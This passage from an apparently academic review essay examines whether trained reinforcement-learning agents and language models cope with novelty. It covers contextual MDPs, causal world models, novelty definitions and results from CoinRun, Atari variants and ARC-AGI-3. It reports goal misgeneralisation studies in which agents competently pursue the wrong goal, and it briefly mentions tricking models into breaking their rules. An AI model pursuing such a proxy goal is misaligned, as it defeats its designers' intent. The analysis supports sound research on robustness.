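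Other researchers have tried to formalise parts of the problem. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) work with a range of probabilities instead of a single value. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two options that each give a reward of 1 or nothing. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chances of a reward at every step, keeping them between 0.3 and 0.7 for one option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. Because past results are no guide, the agent plans for the worst case and prefers the option that can't fall below 0.4, even after the other has given more rewards. The agent still knows every possible outcome and the limits of each range, whereas Lehman and colleagues are concerned with situations in which nobody could have specified these in advance.

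In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can reach states it didn't know existed. When it reaches one, it first estimates each action's value as that action's average value across the states it already knows, then revises the estimate with experience. Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. Their bound on the total shortfall is comparable to those for algorithms that start out aware of every state.

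The proof requires a fixed set of actions, a finite set of states and what Zhu and colleagues call a *homeland condition*, under which unknown states are very unlikely to be more valuable than the average known state. Each episode also restarts from the same familiar place. Such an agent might well eat the strange mushroom if eating had been rewarded on average, and in the proof its death would be one bad episode among many. Zhu and colleagues show that unknown unknowns can be partly treated formally, but their result applies to an agent that can fail repeatedly and learn from it. They do not present the work as a reply to Lehman and colleagues.

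### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Most species that have ever lived are extinct, so comparing today's species with today's trained agents means comparing only the survivors of evolution with all agents, including those that fail. The zebra mussel appears in the argument because it thrived in the Great Lakes and clogged pipes there. Species that arrived and died out at once did no such damage, so they are left out of the comparison.

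Lehman and colleagues' account of evolution offers a partial, indirect answer to this objection. They argue that extinction produces robustness by eliminating "bad (or unlucky)" bets. Whether the survivors are robust or merely lucky depends on how much the lineages differed to begin with.

Suppose that 1,000 lineages face a series of upheavals, and that a sturdy lineage survives each one with probability 0.9 and a fragile one with probability 0.5. If 100 are sturdy at the start, the expected numbers are as follows:

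| | At the start | After five upheavals |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy lineages | 100 | 59 |
| Fragile lineages | 900 | 28 |
| Share that are sturdy | 10% | 68% |
| Average chance of surviving the next upheaval | 54% | 77% |

The filter has left survivors that are better prepared than the original population. But if all 1,000 had been fragile, about 31 would still have survived with the same record, and their chance of surviving the next upheaval would still be 50%. A long record is therefore evidence of robustness only if lineages differ in some lasting way that helps with many kinds of upheaval, including future ones. Toads' avoidance of large moving things looks like such a trait. Hamidi and Deacon note that evolution also involves chance changes that selection did not favour, which is another reason for caution.

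In the table, 913 of the 1,000 lineages died out. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution as a whole is extremely robust and would probably survive a full-scale nuclear war, but that is the robustness of the whole process, and a developer is usually responsible for each robot. A company can't release a thousand kinds of self-driving car and keep the ones that don't crash. It could test them in simulation and discard the failures, but then its designers would again have to think up the upheavals.

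The comparison still shows that robustness of this kind is possible, since individual animals can cope with much that their ancestors never met. It doesn't establish that diversify-and-filter is the only way to get it, or that the method is feasible with the resources available.

### Whether pretrained models count against the argument

Large language models are useful in many open settings, although their developers trained them largely on data collected in advance. Lehman and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument but see no contradiction. They think that extremely varied training data and networks that generalise surprisingly well cover most ordinary situations, so language requires less ability to handle the unknown than one might have supposed. They also allow that models may learn something about Knightian uncertainty from what people have written about it, and that general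 reasoning may help, though they doubt it is sufficient.

They cite the fragility of AI agents, new ways of tricking models into breaking their rules, and the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can pick up unfamiliar skills from a few examples, as evidence that something is missing. They already noted in January 2025 that these puzzles had defeated language models only "until recently", and they cite a 2024 post by François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, on a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3 model. ARC is therefore weaker evidence for their case than it once was, although a high score doesn't show how much a model relied on practice with similar puzzles.

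Nguyen-Hien and colleagues disagree about probability but agree that scale won't remove the problem. They expect there will always be subjects with little written data, such as practical skills that are hard to put into words.

Lehman and colleagues concede that the failures of current models are "a moving target". Their position is also hard to test, because they can attribute a model's success to its training data covering the situation and its failure to a lack of robustness. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would have to establish before the test which situations the training data covered and what would make another situation different in kind.

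## Is a new kind of variation different from a new value?

Lehman and colleagues doubt that zero-shot methods prepare agents for qualitatively new challenges. Their criticism depends on a difference between a new kind of situation and an unusual value of something familiar. Supporters of very broad training can reply that there is no sharp difference, and that enough variety in training will help an agent with both. Kirk and colleagues' definitions don't settle whether there is one, because they allow any training and testing contexts that belong to one contextual MDP.

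### Four ways for a test to be unfamiliar

Suppose that the robot from the earlier friction and gravity example has wheels and a brake, and has to stop on a mark. As before, one factor ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training while the other stays at 1. A later test can differ from training in four ways:

| What is new | Example for the robot | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| A value of a trained factor | Friction of 0.2 | Extrapolation, or interpolation if the value lies inside the trained range |
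| A combination of trained values | Friction and gravity both at 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| A factor that stayed constant in training | Wind, in a simulator whose wind setting stood at zero | New degree of variation |
| Something that the contexts cannot express | A second brake, which gives the robot an extra action | None, because a contextual MDP has a fixed set of actions |

The border between the last two rows depends partly on how the simulator is set up. One simulator may have a wind setting that nobody changed, while another has no wind setting at all. The second simulator's contexts can't include wind until someone adds it, but the robot has exactly the same experience in both. An extra action is a more serious change, because a network with one output for each known action has no output for a new one.

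### Two policies that differ only in wind

Write each context as c = (f, g, w), for friction, gravity and crosswind, and let w be 0 in every training context and every testing context. Now compare two policies. Both judge the floor well and brake at the right moment. The *straight driver* points itself at the mark and holds its wheels straight. The *corrector* steers back whenever it has drifted off its line. In still air the robot never drifts, so the two policies take identical actions. Their scores might be:

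| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap | Return in a crosswind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight driver | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrector | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The tie doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If two policies choose the same actions after every history that can occur when w = 0, then R(π₁, C) = R(π₂, C) for every set C of windless contexts. The test return and the generalisation gap depend only on R, so they are also the same for both policies. Adding training levels or testing more values of friction can't break the tie, because w = 0 in all of them.

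A researcher could make the two policies score differently by switching on the wind, but only after thinking of wind as a factor. Otherwise, something other than the score has to lead the agent to learn one policy rather than the other. The remedies that Kirk and colleagues suggest for extrapolation also apply here. An engineer might supply an inductive bias by building the controller around the distance between the robot and its planned line, so that it would correct drift from any cause. A network already trained to fly drones would have prior knowledge of wind.

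The corrector adapts within an episode, noticing the drift and responding to it. But training without wind gives the agent no reason to learn this. If some training floors had sloped sideways, the straight driver would have lost points on them, and training would have favoured the corrector. Supporters of broad training are in effect betting that, if the training environments are varied enough, most new conditions an agent meets will require a skill that some training variation already rewarded, as a sloping floor rewards correcting for drift.

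### Unseen contexts as hidden information

The logic of the wind example applies equally to new values of a factor that varied in training. If the robot had trained only at frictions of 0.6 and 0.8, two policies could behave identically at both values and differently at 0.7. The practical difference is that a researcher can hold back some friction values and test the agent on them to find out how well the training method copes with unseen friction. This is not possible for a factor that has had only one value, because there are no others to hold back.

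*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows such a tie with a trained agent. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right. A standard algorithm learned to give the label it rated most likely, and if that was wrong, it kept repeating it. The researchers compared it with one version that guessed at random after a mistake and another that worked through the labels in order of likelihood. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both altered versions did better on new ones. The new pictures came from the same collection, so the problem can arise without any new factor.

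Ghosh and colleagues explain this by treating an unseen context as hidden information. In their illustration, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. It has learned to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so it should look through the windows unless it can read more than 95% of new maps. The map shows where the otters are, but their location is effectively hidden from a robot with limited training.

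They formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable MDP in which the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The construction has three steps:

1. The designer chooses a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to possible environments. Each of these is a whole contextual MDP, such as one version of a game with all its levels.
2. The training data D turn the prior into a *posterior*, which gives more weight to environments that fit the data.
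3. At the start of each episode, chance picks one environment M from the posterior, and the agent acts in M without being told which one it is.

Write J_M(π) for the return of policy π in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy's return in the constructed problem,

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true environment is a draw from the prior. The best policy usually needs a memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. It may even choose actions that would be second-best in every single candidate environment, as looking through the windows is. An approximate version of the method, with four linked policies trained on overlapping samples of levels, beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the other.

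For a new factor, the result depends on the prior. Suppose the posterior gives probability q to a world with a crosswind. Both policies score 10 in still air, but in a crosswind the corrector still scores 10 and the straight driver scores 0. The straight driver's expected return is 10(1 − q) and the corrector's is 10, so the corrector is better whenever q is above zero. If watching the line lowers the corrector's score by 0.1 everywhere, its expected return is 9.9, and it is better only when q is above 1%. Ordinary training would then always choose the straight driver, because it scores higher in still air.

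If the designer never thought of wind, q is zero. No amount of windless data can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by another number, and zero times anything is zero. The candidate environments also share one set of actions, so the prior can't include an environment that adds the second brake. Ghosh and colleagues' framework therefore gives a good account of how to act when uncertain about listed possibilities, but it relies on the designer to list them.

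### Any novelty as a point in a larger set

A sceptic can object that wind is not a new kind of variation. If contexts are written as (f, g, w), training covers w = 0 and the test uses some larger w, so the test only requires extrapolation along one axis. The extra action can be treated the same way, by describing every robot as having two brakes and letting the context disconnect one of them during training.

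Kirk and colleagues treat the simulated and real environments in robotics as a single contextual MDP. This combined set of contexts exists even if nobody has listed what reality contains. If every novelty is a point in some larger set of contexts, then whether a variation counts as "new in kind" depends only on how the designer happened to describe the contexts.

The objection is partly right, because a change with a new name may have a familiar effect. Suppose a steady headwind adds 0.1 to the robot's deceleration on a floor where friction times gravity is 0.7. The robot then slows exactly as it would on a windless floor where the product is 0.8, which it has trained on. If it judges the floor by how quickly it slows down, the headwind is a familiar case. But a crosswind pushes the robot sideways, which no combination of friction and gravity ever did, so training did not prepare it for that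 change.

The usual reply is that someone has to write the larger set down before anyone can train on it. Lehman and colleagues argue similarly that Bayesian methods need a defined space of hypotheses before they can calculate any uncertainty. The union of simulation and reality lacks such a definition, so although it is enough to define a test score, a designer can't draw training levels from the part that nobody has described. As with Friedman's "as if" probabilities, an observer can supply the description afterwards, but too late for the designer to use it.

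This reply makes the distinction relative to the description used to generate the training environments, which is enough because that description is on record. Adding w to the description after training changes neither the robot nor its data, and the two policies still tie. Relative to the original description, a crosswind is a new kind of variation, while friction of 0.2 is only a new value. The same reasoning limits what Lehman and colleagues can claim. Another designer may have listed a novelty that the first one missed, so an agent's failure doesn't prove that nobody could have trained for it.

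### States the agent could have reached

The line can also be drawn by what the agent could have encountered in training, however the designer labelled it. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions in the training environments has a non-zero chance of leading to it. Acting from a reachable state leads only to other reachable states, so if a test begins in one, a policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is optimal in the test.

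Their experiments use a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. A test that changes only the agent's starting position in a training task is reachable, because the agent could have moved there during training. A test with new doorways is unreachable, because the agent can't move walls. The researchers trained agents from 40 starting states with different amounts of exploration. Agents that explored more did better from unseen starting positions, even though all the agents had almost the same training scores.

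The agents that explored more also did better in unreachable layouts, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, explain this with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so along the direct routes the colour alone determines the right move. An agent that practises only these routes can learn a rule such as "go down when the background is this colour". If it explores first, it sees every colour in every arm, and colour no longer predicts the right move. In their experiment, a normally trained PPO agent did not generalise to a new background colour, but an agent that began its episodes with pure exploration did.

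An unreachable test need not involve a new kind of variation. Background colour varied in training, so a new colour is only a new value. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that their unreachable tests come from the same distribution as the training tasks. They also doubt that success on reachable tests counts as generalisation, since a policy that had memorised the right move for every reachable state would succeed too.

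The crosswind differs from both the new doorways and the new colour. An agent wandering around the cross can discover that colour is irrelevant, which also helps it with colours it has never seen. But the robot is never pushed sideways while wandering around a windless floor, so it can't learn there how to steer when that happens.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment. A causal model records which variables influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can predict what will happen when someone interferes with a variable, which a table of past correlations can't do in general.

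They consider *local interventions*, which alter one variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, and random mixtures of these. Setting friction to 0.3 and shifting an object two metres to the left are both local interventions. The agent's regret after a change, δ, is its shortfall from the best possible score.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. In a simplified example with one variable, an agent earns 1 point for correctly saying whether a bridge is icy, and ice is present with probability p. An experimenter clears the ice with probability q and tells the agent q, so the probability of ice becomes (1 − q)p. A perfect agent says "icy" as long as this is above one half. If it switches its answer at q = 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p must be 0.8. The experimenter can therefore work out the probability of ice from the agent's behaviour alone.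 If the switching point moves when the experimenter also changes the air temperature, then temperature must influence ice.

Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of variables. For almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the full causal model of everything that affects the score. If the agent's regret is δ rather than zero, some weak causal links may be impossible to recover, and each recovered probability is off by at most γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small. The researchers also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

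The result supports part of the case for broad training. If an agent has low regret across a large enough set of changes, its policy contains the information in a causal model, so it can't be relying on surface tricks. That model would also be useful for other goals that involve the same variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests this is part of a wider pattern, in which different abilities, such as coping with new domains or new tasks, require different degrees of causal knowledge.

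The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to unknown situations. It covers changes to a given set of variables, and Richens and Everitt say that changing the set itself is not naturally an intervention. If wind is one of the variables, an agent that copes with every change to them must know how wind acts, but the theorem implies nothing about wind if it is left out. The theorem also covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to it.

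They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because coping with an unannounced change is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

Richens and Everitt conclude that if a learning method produces good policies for a large set of changes, its training data and built-in assumptions together must be enough to identify the causal model. Their example is a method that learns how often features and labels occur together. Such data generally can't show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, so they can't support good performance after every change to either one. Similarly, in the wind example, data from still air contain no information about what wind does, so an agent that copes with wind must get that knowledge elsewhere.

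### How open-world researchers define novelty

Researchers in open-world learning, who build agents to detect and handle unexpected changes, have tried to define novelty directly. *NovelGym* (2024), a platform for testing such agents, starts with a transformation of an environment, which may change the layout, the recipes for making objects, the available actions, or the effect of an action in some state. Whether the change is a novelty depends on the agent's knowledge, perception and way of representing the world. If someone flips a room's layout, an agent that navigates by a fixed map faces a novelty, while an agent that steers by laser range-finder may not.

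NovelGym's definition is broader than the contextual MDP in one respect, because it includes changes to the set of actions. *NovGrid* (2022), a similar test platform, keeps the actions and observations fixed, though it allows the effect of an action to change. NovelGym's definition is also looser than the fourfold table. It counts both a flipped layout and a new law of motion as possible novelties, while the table separates a new value from a new factor.

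One problem with making novelty relative to the agent is that an agent that copes could always be said not to have met anything new. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defines novelties as situations that violate explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. By this definition, the crosswind would be a novelty for the straight driver but might not be for the corrector, which arguably never assumed it would stay on its line.

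*RAPid-Learn* (2022) goes furthest in this direction. It defines novelties as encounters that the agent can't work out from its reasoning or experience and that halt its plan. No agent could succeed on such a novelty at the first attempt, so the claim that zero-shot agents fail on novelty would be true by definition.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) bases novelty on how dissimilar the world is from the agent's experience, and lets researchers choose the dissimilarity measure and other ingredients. Each choice gives a different theory of novelty. Under this framework, the sceptic's point about descriptions still holds, but researchers have to state which description they are using.

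### A definition that both sides could test

For the dispute to be testable, the definition of a new kind can't depend on whether the agent succeeds, and it has to refer to the training that the agent actually had. A test could count as new in kind when it meets four conditions:

1. It changes a factor that had a single value throughout the agent's training.
2. The change leads to sequences of observations that no behaviour in training could have produced.
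3. The test is solvable in one episode, as shown by a comparison agent that trained with the factor varying, receives the same observations and does well.
4. Someone other than the designer chooses the factor, after training has ended.

The first condition excludes unfamiliar friction values and new background colours. The second excludes the headwind, which the robot can't distinguish from a grippier floor. The crosswind meets both conditions, and it counts as new in kind for both the corrector and the straight driver. The third condition rules out impossible tests and provides a score for comparison. The fourth stops designers from preparing for the test in advance.

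Under this definition, results could count against either side. If broadly trained agents did nearly as well as the comparison agents on most new factors, Lehman and colleagues' claim about current methods would be wrong in the sense defined here. If the agents did well on unfamiliar values but failed on most new factors, enlarging a generator's range of values would look like a poor substitute for adding factors. The test would need many factors, because success on any one of them could come from a lucky overlap, like the sloping floor.

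Lehman and colleagues could still object that such tests include only factors that people thought of and could build. Choosing the factors after training partly answers this objection, since the designer can't foresee the choice, but the success rate on these factors doesn't give the probability of success on ones nobody can imagine. The first condition is also hard to check for an agent pretrained on internet data. Extra actions need a separate test with agents that can learn of a new action during the episode, for instance from a written description. An agent with a fixed list of outputs would fail regardless of what it had learned.

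## Do trained agents cope with kinds of variation absent from training?

Lehman and colleagues judged zero-shot methods by reading the literature. Other researchers have run experiments in which they change something that stayed the same throughout an agent's training and measure how well the agent copes. In one experiment, moving a coin causes agents to fail. In a much more recent one, a language model works out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human tester.

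### The moved coin

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents got no training on the altered levels, and because their networks had no memory, they couldn't adapt during an episode. They still dodged monsters and pits, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

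Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report results for a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A program that ignored the screen and kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. A player who runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

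Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. As with the two robots in still air, training scores could not distinguish an agent that had learned to find the coin from one that had learned to move right, because the coin always lay at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues think that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and that "move right" is easier than "find the coin". To check whether their agent was heading for the wall instead, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

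They also tested whether such an agent is lost or is competently doing the wrong thing. In a small grid world, they compared two explanations of an agent's path, one that it was trying to reach some square and the other that it was following a rule with no aim. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when an agent walked to where its goal used to be, but 0.0674 when an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved. An agent with the wrong goal does not fail gracefully, because it goes on using its skills, whereas a stuck agent has at least stopped.

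### How much variation repairs it

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to reduce the failure greatly, and larger shares reduced it further. Coin position is no longer new to these agents, because some of their training levels are exactly like the test.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a stricter test. Agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. This is extrapolation, since the test positions lay far outside the trained range. The study also shows that adding levels does not make up for failing to vary the right factor. Agents trained on levels drawn from a pool of almost 100 million, with the coin always at the end, still ran past it in the test. They earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

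The amount of variation that an agent needs in training depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and in testing it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

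These results favour the designers' position once a designer knows which factor matters, because varying the coin position a little takes almost no effort. They also support the critics, because designers can't tell from the standard CoinRun score that coin position needs attention. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that many features stay fixed in any training, such as plentiful clean water or the absence of a world war, and that nobody can vary them all. It also concedes that many of its examples were built to produce the failure, so they don't show how often it happens. It proposes measuring the fraction of fixed features that cause trouble when they change, which is the figure most needed to settle the dispute.

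Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent after the change instead. Their agent recorded images from 50 altered levels without reward, and an algorithm used them to propose two possible goals, the coin and the right-hand end. A person chose the correct one by picking between two pictures. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on altered levels, rewarding itself for reaching that goal, and got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. The method breaks the zero-shot rule by using altered levels before the test, and the company that ran the test owns the algorithm.

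### An untrustworthy guide

An agent with a memory might notice that something has changed and adjust. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* gave that chance to an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner left.

In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see its rewards, so it had evidence that it was going to the wrong places. But no training partner had been wrong, so the agent had never gained anything by ignoring one. The researchers cite a proposal to train with a wider range of partners, which again requires somebody to think of unreliable partners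 first.

### Easier versions of Atari games

If an agent scores lower after a game is changed, the new version may only be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars in one variation. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

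*HackAtari* (2024) describes a toolkit that changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs, because the games' source code is not public. The first version had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

The agents came from several standard learning algorithms. Each trained for 200 million frames on the ordinary version of one game and then played the variations without further training. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every algorithm's typical score fell. The researchers also compared the agents with about 130 people on 15 games, using one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the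 agents that learned from the screen image alone, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

An agent can play a game well without having learned what a person would expect. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this clue. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, which removes the clue but should not make the game harder.

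Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Colour changes barely affected them, and one type, which chooses its actions with simple decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still hurt these agents badly. These later results only partly support the 2024 paper's claim that agents built from explicit skills can easily adjust to modified games.

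There are several reasons not to read the comparison as a general measure of how agents handle novelty:

- The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them, so "10 out of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail.
- The people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, and they played it last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. The agents' parameters stayed fixed.
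- Removing enemies can also remove points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, so a good player may score less when there are none.
- Each agent had trained on a single version of its game, with none of the varied levels that zero-shot methods use.

The last reason matters most here. The study is strong evidence that a high score on one fixed game is a poor guide to performance on altered copies of it, but researchers on zero-shot generalisation already believed this, and the study doesn't test their methods. The human players already had a lifetime's experience of objects, roads and opponents, so their success may owe as much to broad training as to a better way of learning.

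### Detecting a change and coping with it

An agent may score poorly after a change because it didn't notice the change, noticed it but didn't understand it, or understood it but couldn't act on it. The score alone doesn't distinguish these failures, so SAIL-ON, the DARPA research programme, separates the ability to *detect* a novelty from the abilities to *characterise* it and *adapt* to it. In the crosswind example, the robot detects the novelty when it notices that it is off its line, characterises it by working out that something is pushing it sideways, and adapts by steering back.

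An agent can reach one stage without reaching another. The corrector copes with wind without identifying it as new. A robot with a good novelty detector and no other skill would detect that it was drifting and continue to drift. The CoinRun agent that jumped at the wall showed no sign of reaching even the first stage.

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026), a SAIL-ON-funded study, measured how much a change of rules affects players that follow fixed, hand-written strategies and so can't adapt. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Normally each earns 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Kejriwal and colleagues played 30 strategies against one another under these payoffs, then repeated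 the tournament under 20 altered sets of payoffs.

Some changes, such as multiplying every payoff by 100, did not affect the results. Others reversed the strategies' ranking. In one, a player who cooperated with a defector earned 15,200 points and the defector earned 1,110, so cooperative strategies beat the ones that usually exploit them. Over the 20 changes, 27 of the 30 strategies had a shift in average score that was significant at the 99% level, and one more had a shift significant at the 95% level. Strategies that always cooperate or always defect varied most, while tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, was much steadier.

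These scores are each player's share of a fixed total, so A(i, j) + A(j, i) = 1 for any two players i and j, and the average over all players is one half before and after any change. A new rule can change the ranking but not the average score. The tests therefore count gains as well as losses, and their results are not failure rates.

Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as making the players swap hands before they show them. A player that chose its actions at random had the best average score across the rule changes. The researchers suggest that rule changes do little to disrupt such a player because it has no pattern to break. But even under the ordinary rules, the random player won 76% of the money against one of the more elaborate strategies, so its score may reflect weak opponents more than an ability to cope with new rules.

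None of these strategies was trained, so the study can't show how training affects an agent. It does show that the size of a rule change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 looks like a drastic change but has no effect, while reordering them can overturn the ranking.

### Games without instructions

None of the agents described so far had the very broad training that some researchers expect to solve the problem. The best-known recent test of systems with such training is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

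Each game consists of several levels, and the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The games rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals, and use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

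The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the other games in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game has been solved by somebody, not that a typical person solves them all.

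The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human reference player takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the reference player scores 25%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15. An agent that matched the reference player on the first level of every such game, and got no further, would score 6.7%.

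At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. This is far less than the reward for finishing every tutorial level efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

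The agent's parameters stay fixed during a game, but it can learn from one level to the next. If the whole game counts as one episode, ARC-AGI-3 tests zero-shot generalisation with adaptation, and it demands much more adaptation than CoinRun or Procgen does. Astra's notes show that it did adapt, inventing a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned.

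### What explains the rise

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory tools, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense a long record instead of cutting it off.

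OpenAI had argued for this approach in July. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an even larger effect:

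| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the progress between models. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The technology site TNW published the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

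The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. But for testing whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar game, preserving its reasoning seems legitimate, because the zero-shot rule allows a policy to use the whole history of its episode. OpenAI also uses the two settings in its ordinary products, so they are not special preparation for these games.

The visual format may explain part of the low scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.40%, finished every level of all five without being told the rules. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and have no exact equivalent in text, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and finishing a level is a lower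 bar than finishing it efficiently. Still, the model was evidently better at discovering rules than its official score suggested.

The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. In one of its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of a public game unaided, and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed for other public games. The foundation argues that the model could therefore read the grid. On another public game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without that software, so strategies that people wrote for a few games did not carry over to all of them.

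Practice on similar games is a more serious rival explanation for the later scores. A company could generate huge numbers of games in the same format, let a model play them, and train it on its successes. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

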